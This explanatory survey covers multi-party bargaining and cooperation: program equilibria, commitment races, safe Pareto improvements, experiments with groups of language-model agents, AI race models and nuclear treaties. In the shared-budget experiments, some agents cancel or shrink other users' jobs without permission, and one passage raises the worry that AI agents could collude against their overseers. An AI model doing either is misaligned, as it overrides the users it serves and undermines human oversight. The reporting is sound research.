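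Suppose both parties submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each party gets 2. A party that submits any other program gets at most 1, because the other party's program cheats. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, because neither party gains by changing its program.

For n parties, the program contains a table of n² entries. The entries list what each party does when all the texts match and, for each possible offender, what every other party does to minimize that offender's payoff. Five towns need 25 entries and a hundred towns need 10,000. Tennenholtz proved that, for any number of parties, such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each party at least the payoff the others could hold it to.

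This removes the need for patience. In the water example, town B kept its valve shut only if its discount factor was above about 0.65. If programs control the water and read one another first, the others shut B out before it can take anything, and B gets 4 units instead of 20.

Programs can also make threats credible. A minimum-participation clause deters free-riding only if the remaining countries cannot drop the clause when one country stays out. They could not drop it if each country's emissions cuts were controlled by a program that nobody can change and that makes the cuts only if all the programs' texts match.

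Tennenholtz's theorem covers only one party deviating at a time, so A, B and C could still submit new programs together and build their own plant. Like the folk theorem for patient players, it also leaves open which of many possible agreements the parties will choose.

Comparing texts is also fragile. If each of a hundred parties has a 1% chance of submitting the wrong version, all the texts match only 37% of the time. A more tolerant program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain that two such programs cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each is waiting for the other. However, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it may be impossible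 to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

### Programs that simulate one another

A program can also run the other program to see what it does. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a version for two parties. With a small probability, say 10%, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its action. The simulated program may start a simulation of its own, but eventually one of them cooperates without simulating, which ends the chain after nine simulations on average.

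Suppose there are three parties, and each program cooperates unconditionally 10% of the time and otherwise simulates the other two. Each simulation then starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the process has only a one-in-nine chance of ever finishing. Cooper and colleagues call this a "hydra of simulations". With ten parties, the process is certain to finish only if each program cooperates unconditionally at least 8/9 of the time, which would do little to deter cheating.

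Programs can sometimes sustain cooperation by each simulating just one randomly chosen party. Suppose each of three parties can either give everyone, including itself, 1 unit or keep 2 units for itself. If the programs sometimes cooperate unconditionally and otherwise copy the party they simulate, no party gains by cheating as long as the unconditional cooperation happens at most a third of the time. With 100 parties, the limit rises to almost one half, so adding parties does not make cooperation harder to sustain. The programs don't need to identify who cheated first, because they punish everyone at once.

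The shortcut fails when only the offender should be punished. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, party 1 can punish party 2 or party 3 only by taking 3 units from one and giving them to the other. If party 1's program simulates party 2 and finds that it cheats, party 1 cannot tell which of them to punish, because party 2 may be the original offender or may be responding to party 3.

Cooper and colleagues solve this with a shared source of randomness, such as a list of random numbers that all the programs receive. Each program uses the list to work out how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place. It simulates all the parties in each of those rounds by giving them shortened versions of the list, then responds to the whole history. Simulated programs always have fewer earlier rounds to examine, so the process ends.

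With this method, programs for any number of parties can sustain any feasible outcome that is strictly better for each party than the worst outcome the others could force on it. The amount of computation is manageable if the programs store their results, because each round then needs only n different simulations, where n is the number of parties. With 100 parties and nine earlier rounds, that makes 900 simulations.

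Without shared randomness, some agreements among three parties fail. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates with 30 gold pieces, who get 10 each if all cooperate. A pirate who runs off gets 14, unless both of the others hire lawyers, and then everyone gets 9. Suppose pirate 1's program runs off 75% of the time. The other two can each detect this at most 75% of the time, and because their random numbers are independent, they both hire lawyers at most about 56% of the time. Pirate 1 therefore gets more than 10 on average however they respond. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely only on simulation cannot secure full cooperation in this game.

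This difficulty arises because the punishment works only if two parties act together. Independent randomness is enough for any number of parties if each party's action changes the others' payoffs by an amount that does not depend on what anyone else does. Harstad's emissions example has this form, since one country's extra cuts benefit other countries by the same amount regardless of how much those countries cut their own emissions.

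### Racing to commit

Once parties can bind themselves, each has a reason to do so before the terms are settled. Suppose all five towns must sign, and E installs an unchangeable program that rejects any deal giving E less than 70 of the plant's 100 units. The other four can still get 7.5 units each, which beats the 4 from their wells, so accepting is their best option. But if D and E both install such programs before seeing the other's, the two towns together demand 140 units, and all five are left with 4.

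*The Commitment Races problem* describes how this pressure could lead parties to commit before thinking carefully. In one scenario, two AI systems resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and when they meet they go to war. Such a clash can arise in the earlier three-party example, where party 1 would gain 1.33 under the Nash solution and party 2 would gain 1 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but the two can gain at most 2 between them.

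The table shows how the chance of a clash changes with the number of parties. The parties divide a fixed sum, all must agree, and each chooses a final demand independently. An aggressive party demands 20% more than an equal share.

| Number of parties | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% are aggressive on average, the rest demand an equal share | 19% | 41% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 10% are aggressive on average, the rest demand 10% less than that | 19% | 8% | 1% | under 0.1% |
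| 50% are aggressive on average, the rest demand 10% less than that | 75% | 81% | 83% | over 99.9% |

If the moderate parties demand their full share, a single aggressive party causes a clash, and a large group almost certainly contains one. If they demand less, the outcome depends on the average demand. Extreme demands average out as the group grows, so a clash becomes less likely if the average is below an equal share and almost certain if it is above. If agreement does not have to be unanimous, the others could also leave out an aggressive party they do not need.

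Such clashes can still happen when code is readable, because each party chooses its program before reading the others'. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two people send software assistants to arrange a meeting. Each person has a favourite slot, worth 3 to that person and 1 to the other, and a third slot is worth 1 to both. A flexible program demands its owner's favourite slot unless the other program makes an unconditional demand. If both people expect the other to send a flexible program, both send programs that demand their owner's favourite unconditionally, and the meeting never happens.

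### Agreeing on a less harmful way to fail

Parties who cannot rule out a clash can agree in advance to make it less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the idea goes back to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016.

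In Fearon's example, a war over $100 is worth only $30 to each of the two states because fighting is costly. If they instead let their programs simulate the war and give the money to the simulated winner, each can expect $50. The loser of Powell's lottery might reject the result, but could not if the programs already controlled the money.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation clause to each party's ordinary bargaining program. When the ordinary programs would produce a bad outcome, the clause replaces it with a better one if every other program has a clause that specifies the same replacement. Otherwise the original outcome stands. For the two people arranging a meeting, the replacement could be the third slot. A party loses nothing by including the clause, as long as the others do not bargain harder against parties that have it.

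DiGiovanni and colleagues prove this for any number of parties and find that additional parties bring no "qualitatively new challenges". But the expected benefit can shrink quickly, because a single party without the clause prevents renegotiation for everyone. Suppose avoiding a real conflict is worth 20 units to each party, and each of the others has a 95% chance of including the clause. Including it is then worth about 16 units on average with five parties, but only 0.12 with a hundred. Even a little effort spent checking the other programs would then remove the incentive. If all parties used the same standard software, though, it could include the clause by default.

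Because the parties might also insist on different replacements, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each party name a set of acceptable ones. They show that, under further assumptions about what the parties believe, each party can be sure of doing at least as well as it would in the efficient agreement that is worst for it. When parties divide money, that agreement gives the party nothing and the others everything. The guarantee therefore doesn't help when war is worth $30 to each side, but it would if war left both sides worse off than complete surrender.

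Making failed negotiations less harmful could also encourage parties to demand more. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, explains that parties may therefore join only if their participation does not make the others bargain harder. To check this, each party has to know what every other program would have demanded if the checking party had refused to join. Two parties need two checks, and a hundred need 9,900. DiGiovanni also writes that the 2024 paper's method for naming sets of replacements needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

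Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study improvements that rely on commitments the parties can verify only afterwards. Such commitments may be easier to arrange, but in some of the paper's settings, deciding whether an improvement exists is computationally hard.

### What the code does not show

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models understand other programs. The models read 239 programs for playing a repeated game and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was correct about 88% of the time. The models did worse on programs that made random choices.

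Newer models may well do better, but a large group requires very high accuracy. If errors are independent, a model that judges a program correctly 88% of the time will judge all of four other programs correctly 60% of the time, and all of 99 others almost never. Even with 99.9% accuracy, it would misjudge at least one of 99 programs about 9% of the time.

Those programs were written in ordinary code, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast with the opaque weights of a neural network. A party could publish all the weights of a learned system without anyone being able to tell what the system would do in a crisis. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' policies, which avoids the need for proofs but gives up their certainty.

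Even partial information can help programs cooperate. In Duclaux and colleagues' two-party experiments, programs could sustain more cooperation when they knew more about each other. Whether this cooperation is desirable depends on who is cooperating, and Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI agents could collude against the people overseeing them.

Openness might also reduce the problem of private information. In the example of 100 parties who value a project at either 10 or 0, a party that values it at 10 could not claim to value it at 0 if the others could read its true valuation. Cooper and colleagues describe an earlier model by DiGiovanni and Clifton in which programs disclose private information only if the others do too.

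However, a program can bind only what it controls. B could submit a program that never opens its valve and then lay a second pipe. A state could publish the code of one weapons system and keep another secret, or build a new system that its old promises do not cover. A smart contract can seize a party's deposit, but not assets the party keeps elsewhere.

### Whether more capable agents would avoid these failures

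Optimists expect capable agents to find better policies. In the discussion of DiGiovanni's agenda, one reader points to a policy that discourages unfair demands without always rejecting them. If an equal split gives each party 50 and the other party demands 60, an agent can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other party then expects slightly less than 50, so it would have done better to ask for a fair share. DiGiovanni replies that the other party may already have committed itself, expecting a different response.

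The policy also needs coordination in a larger group. Suppose one of 100 parties demands 20% more than an equal share, and all the others must accept. If each of the 99 accepts independently with probability 5/6, they will almost never all accept. They could use one shared random number to accept or refuse together, but they would first have to agree on what counts as fair.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that artificial superintelligence could escape such races. Its author soon noted a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might prevent a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster. *The Commitment Races problem* is also cautious about how serious the danger is.

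The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that if agents with different bargaining rules look for a common one, every candidate will favour some of them over others, so choosing a rule is another bargaining problem. People from different societies also disagree about fair offers. In a 2005 study of 15 small-scale societies, average offers in a game about dividing money ranged from 25% to 57%.

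The Center suggests that developers coordinate before they know whom each rule would favour. They could build systems with compatible bargaining rules, or build one joint system. But a joint system prevents conflict between systems only if every developer takes part. If only some join, the joint-bargaining paradox applies, and those that bargain as one could get a smaller combined share than if they bargained separately.

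## What experiments with groups of AI agents show

Programs that read one another's code are still mostly theoretical. Today's AI agents work with shared calendars, budgets and codebases, and interact through messages and tools. Researchers have tested groups of such agents, nearly all built on language models, in negotiations and games of two to 256 participants.

Some of the failures in these experiments are strategic: an agent bargains badly or does well for itself at the others' expense. Others are coordination failures, in which the agents' aims allow a good outcome but their actions don't fit together, because everyone takes the same road or waits for somebody else to act. Better incentives can help with strategic failures, but coordination failures require something that makes the agents act differently from one another, or an agreed order of priorities.

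### Negotiations with up to ten agents

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023) introduced a test in which six agents negotiate over a building project. The options on five issues, such as the height of a tower, combine into 720 possible deals. Each agent has private scores for the options and a minimum total score. A deal passes if at least five of the six agents reach their minimum, including the two that hold vetoes. Of the 720 deals, 55 pass, and 12 of those meet all six agents' minimums.

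In the original study, GPT-4 reached a passing deal in 81% of games and satisfied all six parties in 33%. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the test with other models. A DeepSeek model trained to reason satisfied all six most often, in 65% of games, and reached a passing deal in 90%. They also tested a simple rule in which each agent in turn changes the current proposal, one randomly chosen issue at a time, until it meets that agent's minimum. This rule satisfied all six in 47% of games, more than GPT-4 did, so much of GPT-4's trouble came from how it bargained and not from the number of parties.

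GPT-4o mini reached more agreements with fewer players, as the original study had found. Part of that increase is arithmetic, because when a party without a veto drops out, every deal that passed before still passes, and some that failed now pass. The replication included only 20 games per setting, so a success rate of 55% could easily be off by 20 points in either direction.

A greedy agent made deals much less likely when it had a veto than when it didn't. GPT-4's success rate fell from 81% to 57% when the prompt told one party without a veto to maximise its own score, and to 27% when the greedy party had a veto and made the final proposal. Making all six parties greedy lowered it only to 26%. The theory of holding out would predict this, since one indispensable party is enough to block a deal. The effect of a greedy party without a veto is less certain, because with GPT-4o mini the success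 rate rose from 55% to 80%.

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with more than 30 models and up to ten agents. The agents divided items, bargained over a treaty, or decided which public projects to fund. Models that rank higher on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between models' answers, increased the total gains but took more from weaker agents. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurs within the range of today's leading models. Of the three games, the treaty game was the least destabilized by differences in capability. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably get it better terms.

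Weaker agents in a larger group may not protect themselves by combining against a strong one. The Princeton thesis *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) found in preliminary runs with more than two agents that capable agents could keep their advantages and sometimes increased them, partly through the coalitions that formed. In two of its three games, the thesis measures exploitation relative to the Nash solution.

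In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents told about their partner's preferences took them into account accurately and early in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. Tests with only two parties can hide weaknesses. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), an agent trained on isolated negotiations made far fewer matches once rival agents competed with it for scarce demand. Training it against rivals prevented that collapse, but it then failed because the inputs it received in use did not match those it had seen in training.

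### Agents that sort themselves into groups

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, let agents choose partners for answering questions that need mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, one agent could move to another group or go off alone. They counted a division into groups as stable if no single agent wanted to move. Unlike under the core, a division could therefore be stable even if several agents would rather leave together, and unstable because one agent wanted to join a group that would not welcome it. The agents ran on models from 2024, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.

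With an ordinary prompt, 42% of runs ended in a stable division. When the prompt led the agents through each group's skills and costs step by step, 73% did. With the step-by-step prompt, the rate fell as the number of agents grew.

| Number of agents | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in a stable division | 82% | 73% | 65% | 57% |
| Average number of rounds | 7.2 | 11.4 | 18.7 | 28.3 |

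The experiment stopped every run after 30 rounds and counted it as unstable if an agent would still have moved. At ten agents, the average number of rounds was close to that limit, so some of the decline may only mean that larger groups needed more time. Guo and colleagues report the number of runs only for groups of six.

A more basic problem is that "stable" here refers to the agents' answers when asked whether they wanted to move, not to their payoffs. In the paper's formula, a group's value is the average of its best scores in the three skills, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for k members. The members split this value equally. A GPT-4 agent with an average score of 0.72 gets 0.57 by working alone, while even two agents with perfect scores would make only 0.63 together, or about 0.32 each. By this formula every agent should work alone, yet the groups had about two members on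 average.

The experiment is better evidence about consistency. When agents were asked the same question again, they gave the same answer 86% of the time with the longer prompt and 64% with the ordinary one, and stability was higher when consistency was higher. If a division holds only when every close decision comes out consistently, at 86% it survives five such decisions 47% of the time and ten 22% of the time. Larger groups face more close decisions, so inconsistent agents can keep changing the division even when nobody has anything to gain.

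### Separate agents and a shared budget

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different users and share something scarce. It compared teams in which each user had their own agent to a single agent, called a coordinator, that served everyone. In one setting, 4, 8 or 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget. In one scenario, four researchers have jobs that need 288 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), but the budget covers only 100 million. All the jobs start automatically, so unless somebody cancels or pauses some of them, much of the budget can go into work that never finishes.

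Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the value of the best possible plan, while a coordinator using the same model achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Without messaging, Opus 5 teams achieved 7% and Sonnet 5 teams achieved 2%.

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. Multiplying the team size by the share of agents that ever acted gives the average number of active agents.

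| | Team of 4 | Team of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5: share of agents that ever acted | 66% | 10% |
| Sonnet 5: number that acted | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol: share of agents that ever acted | 82% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-sol: number that acted | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The teams of 16 thus had about as many active agents as the teams of 4. In the theory of volunteering, people stay passive in large groups because their own effort is unlikely to matter. That explanation fits poorly here, since an agent that never acts also leaves its own user's jobs unprotected. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of team size, because the teams of 4 worked on ten scenarios and the teams of 16 on seven others, with different jobs and budgets.

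Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised the Claude teams' results at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points of the best possible plan. Teams with a lead and an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value did better than the coordinator for 4 and 8 users, but not for 16. That comparison favours the lead, which was told to spend the budget where it did the most good, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

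A lead helps only if it has priorities to work from. Paliskara and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which four agents had to get software changes tested and merged before a deadline. In the hardest scenario, Opus 5 teams achieved 65% of what the best plan would have. Adding a lead without further guidance reduced this to 38%. Telling every agent the release manager's order of priority, without adding a lead, raised it to 97%. The experimenters supplied that order, whereas parties with opposed aims would have to bargain over it, and each would want its own job near the top.

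Some agents imposed a settlement by cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without permission. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had better results for the group than other runs of the same scenario. A high group total can therefore include losses that some users never agreed to.

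Late messages caused another kind of failure. When 4, 8 or 16 assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent placing the order was sent the request in at least 94% of runs, but had it in view when ordering in only 47–67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed orders with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of reruns with the check, compared with 46% without it.

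The size of the gap depends on more than the number of agents. In a simulated clinic with 17 to 52 patients' agents, Opus 5 teams handled 70.5% of urgent cases properly and a coordinator handled 84.3%, a smaller gap than with the computing budget. The teams reached 95.3% when instructed to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what other callers reported. Agents that all work for one goal can cooperate in far greater numbers. Paliskara and colleagues mention OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, then a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, by a large number of agents working together.

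### When identical agents choose alike

Agents built on the same model tend to react to the same message in the same way. This can help when they should all do the same thing, as with Tennenholtz's programs, which cooperated because their code matched, but it does harm when they should make different choices.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day. Each trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. The researchers varied the message sent to all the agents.

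| Daily message | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was emptier yesterday | 64 minutes |
| Which road was emptier, with a warning that others may switch to it | 95 minutes |

After the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road because they expected everyone else to leave it. Selfishness cannot explain this, because with 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. The pattern persisted for 100 days.

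This experiment also has the cleanest comparison of group sizes, because the roads, messages and model stayed the same. Travel took 71 minutes with yesterday's times and 95 minutes with the warning, whether there were 20 agents or 50. Growth did no harm, but it also didn't shorten travel as it would have for more varied drivers, because copies of one model have few differences to average out. If each driver flipped a coin, individual differences would average out, and the expected time would be 60 + 40/n minutes, or 62 minutes for 20 drivers and 60.8 for 50.

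The result depends on the model. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents also followed the tip less after the warning, but they did not lock onto one road. The GPT model did not lock onto one road either when it could reason before choosing. Groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents averaged 80, because the people took the road that the agents avoided.

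A similar thing happened when the message was entirely accurate. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 agents sent jobs to two servers. At one stage nine jobs were left, and server A could process six and server B two. Some groups received a record showing that A, which had been out of order, was working again. In 24 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents then chose A every time, so six jobs got done and B stood idle. Each agent had a two-in-three chance of success at A, but any one of them could have switched to B and been certain of success.

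If each agent had picked A at random with a probability of 7/9, the group would have completed an average of about 7.4 of the eight possible jobs. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without explaining its purpose. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents divided themselves between the servers better when the numbers within a group differed than when they were all the same, although the overall share of agents choosing each server hardly changed.

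### When users copy what pays

Experiments on how language models share natural resources go back to GovSim (2024), in which a small group of agents has to limit its fishing to keep the stock from collapsing. Willis, Zhao and colleagues extended this kind of test to groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026). They asked three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies and turn them into code. They requested a strategy that served the group in half of the prompts and a selfish one in the other half. The strategies then played 20-round games in which each received the number of others that had cooperated, but not their identities.

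Increasing group size did little harm when all agents were instructed to favour the group. In the shared-resource game, groups using only Claude's or only GPT's group-minded strategies did well at every size up to 256. Gemini's strategies, however, did well in groups of four but achieved only half of the possible welfare in groups of 64. In a game where at least half of the members must contribute to avert a disaster, larger groups deteriorated faster when most members were selfish.

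Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy more successful users. They ran the simulation for 2,000 generations, with groups of 4 and of 64. In the table, 0% is the worst possible total and 100% is the best.

| | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
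| Averting a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Preserving a resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Within any mixed group, selfish members usually earn more than the others, so users copy them. Group-minded strategies can spread only if some groups consist almost entirely of group-minded users and do so well that users in other groups copy them. If half of all users are group-minded, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of consisting entirely of such users. For a group of 64, the chance is about 1 in 18 quintillion, so all the groups have a similar mix of members, and the selfish ones do better in each group.

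In the public-good game, contributors also got a smaller return as the group grew. Each contribution is doubled and divided equally among the group, so a contributor gets back half of a contribution in a group of 4 but only 3% in a group of 64. The result therefore applies to groups that must divide a fixed return among more members, and it might not hold for a non-rival good. Willis and colleagues conclude that large groups need reputations, communication or limits on what agents can do. Reputations would let agents tell who had cooperated, which they couldn't do in these games.

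### Rules that agents write for themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in a GovSim fishery propose rules and adopt them by majority vote. The rules are short programs that can limit catches, impose penalties, move fish between accounts or expel a member. Each agent needs 7 fish a round, and a run succeeds if the community lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves.

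When the lake could yield 50 fish a round, more than the 35 the agents needed, self-government raised the success rate from 52.5% (21 of 40 runs) to 75% (30 of 40). The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. With almost no slack, the success rate was 5% with or without laws. When the yield fell to 28, enough for exactly four agents, the rate was 2.5% with laws and zero without.

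The agents understood what would save the others, since 17% of their proposals across all three conditions would have expelled a member named on the ballot, but only 1.6% of those proposals passed. Rehm then took one law from an earlier run and changed only the timing of the expulsion. The law got 8% of the votes when it would expel someone immediately and the ballot named that person, and 55% when the expulsion would come later and the ballot did not mention it. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap. Similarly, in the lottery described earlier, everyone would accept a rule for choosing who bears a burden, but the person chosen would refuse to bear it.

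Starting the community with a reserve of 100 fish made expulsion mostly unnecessary. Under the harshest conditions, the reserve raised the success rate to 27.5%, and all five members survived in ten of the 40 runs. Longer reasoning produced the same success rate, but every success involved removing a member. Letting one agent enact laws alone raised the rate less, to 15%. A fund for transfers can therefore replace a decision about whom to exclude, as long as the fund exists before the crisis. Every run had five agents, so these results don't show whether self-government works better or worse in larger groups.

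### Prompts and real stakes

An agent in these games loses nothing of its own when it does badly. Its aims come from the prompt, and small changes in wording can reverse its behaviour. In another of Rehm's tests, one added sentence raised the rate at which agents voted for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. The rates of selfishness or sacrifice in these games are therefore weak evidence of how agents would behave if they controlled real money or served a determined owner. A party with something to lose might hold out more stubbornly than any of these agents, and the experiments with greedy veto holders suggest that such stubbornness could matter a good deal.

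The failures of coordination are more likely to carry over, because they do not depend on the agents' goals. Nine agents each trying to get a job done will still crowd one server if they reason the same way from the same record. Real losses would give users a reason to fix such problems, and several fixes are easy, such as giving agents different numbers or making them read their messages before they pay. But each fix addressed only one problem, and in the road game the agents did not learn to spread out even after a hundred days of slow journeys.

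Similar scores are weak evidence that people and AI agents bargain alike. In a multiplayer trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people captured 59% of the possible surplus and language models 62%, but GPT-4o and the people used substantially different strategies. Many of the benchmarks also measure points rather than results for a user. Paliskara and colleagues criticize GovSim and CoopEval, a 2026 comparison of mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, for this. Their own tasks are closer to ordinary work, though the users and budgets are still simulated.

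Outside the laboratory, automated systems have overused a shared resource without anyone asking them to harm it. Willis and colleagues cite the crawlers that visit small code-hosting websites to collect training data for language models. Each crawler downloaded what its owner wanted, but their combined traffic took some of the sites down.

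## Agreements to restrain powerful technology

Some technologies could do irreparable damage, so the parties able to build them might all gain by agreeing to develop them more slowly. Each party would gain even more if its rivals slowed down and it did not.

### Teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e = 0, a team does not mind who wins safely, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

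Suppose that μ = 1 and that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, whether there are two teams (from 50% to 51%) or five (from 20% to 21%). But the lower safety harms the team only if it wins, which is less likely with more teams. Each team therefore chooses safety s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, and safety falls as n grows.

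The table gives the risk of disaster for μ = 1 and e = 0.5.

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 82% |

When all capabilities are public, only the gap between the leader and the runner-up matters. The runner-up can overtake by giving up that much safety, and will do so if it prefers winning with a riskier AI to losing. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety level no higher than its lead divided by e. If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4. Adding teams reduces the average lead, from 0.33 with two teams to 0.09 with ten.

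Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the risk. In the table, teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, are always the safest. Teams that know only their own capability take more risk than those that know every team's. Enmity (e) matters at least as much as information. When e rises from 0.5 to 1, the risk that two uninformed teams accept rises from zero to 50%.

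Additional teams can also reduce the risk. If e is only 0.05 and each team knows just its own capability, the risk is 31% with five teams and 37% with two. The best of five teams is usually more capable than the best of two, so it can win while taking more precautions. A wider spread of capability also lowers the risk. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, five fully informed teams accept a 27% risk instead of 67%.

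According to the reference article *AI race*, the model fits any technology that gives most of its benefits to the first developer and that teams can develop faster by relaxing precautions. The model takes the number of teams as given. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2020) let teams decide how much to spend and found that only the most competitive enter a winner-takes-all race. The number of serious contenders may therefore stay small as long as the technology is expensive.

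*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds the time needed to achieve dominance to a model of the race. If developers can achieve dominance soon, those that ignore safety win and society is worse off. If dominance is a long way off, society would gain from more risk-taking under some conditions, so a rule that suits a short race could do harm in a long one.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's AI can fail. If every developer's system can fail, the risk grows with the number of developers even when they get along very well, just as it grew with the number of towns that could each wreck the water plant's intake.

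### Nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, has about 190 members. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty lets five of these (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. All other members renounce nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

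In the simplest models of environmental treaties, no more than three countries stay in the agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could grow much larger because most members gave up little by joining. A state that cannot build a bomb loses nothing by promising not to, and many states that could build one mainly wanted their neighbours not to build one.

States close to building a nuclear weapon often needed more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programmes. In effect, American security guarantees compensated the few members that gave up a lot by forgoing nuclear weapons.

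A guarantee is reliable only if the guarantor will still have reasons to honour it later. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and in return Russia, the United States and Britain gave assurances about its security and borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never fully controlled the warheads, so it may not have given up a working deterrent, but a state considering a similar bargain now has reason to ask for more than written assurances.

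Inspection works fairly well because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which usually takes large plants to produce. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency account for the material at each declared site, so the information they gather grows with the number of sites. Undeclared sites are harder to monitor. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme, and from 1997 the agency asked members to accept wider inspections. In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's declared plutonium did not match their samples. The discovery led to a decade of crises and deals but did not stop North Korea from building a bomb.

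The largest reductions in nuclear weapons came from talks between two parties. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, nearly nine tenths of them American or Russian. Under the New START treaty of 2010, each country could deploy at most 1,550 strategic warheads and inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

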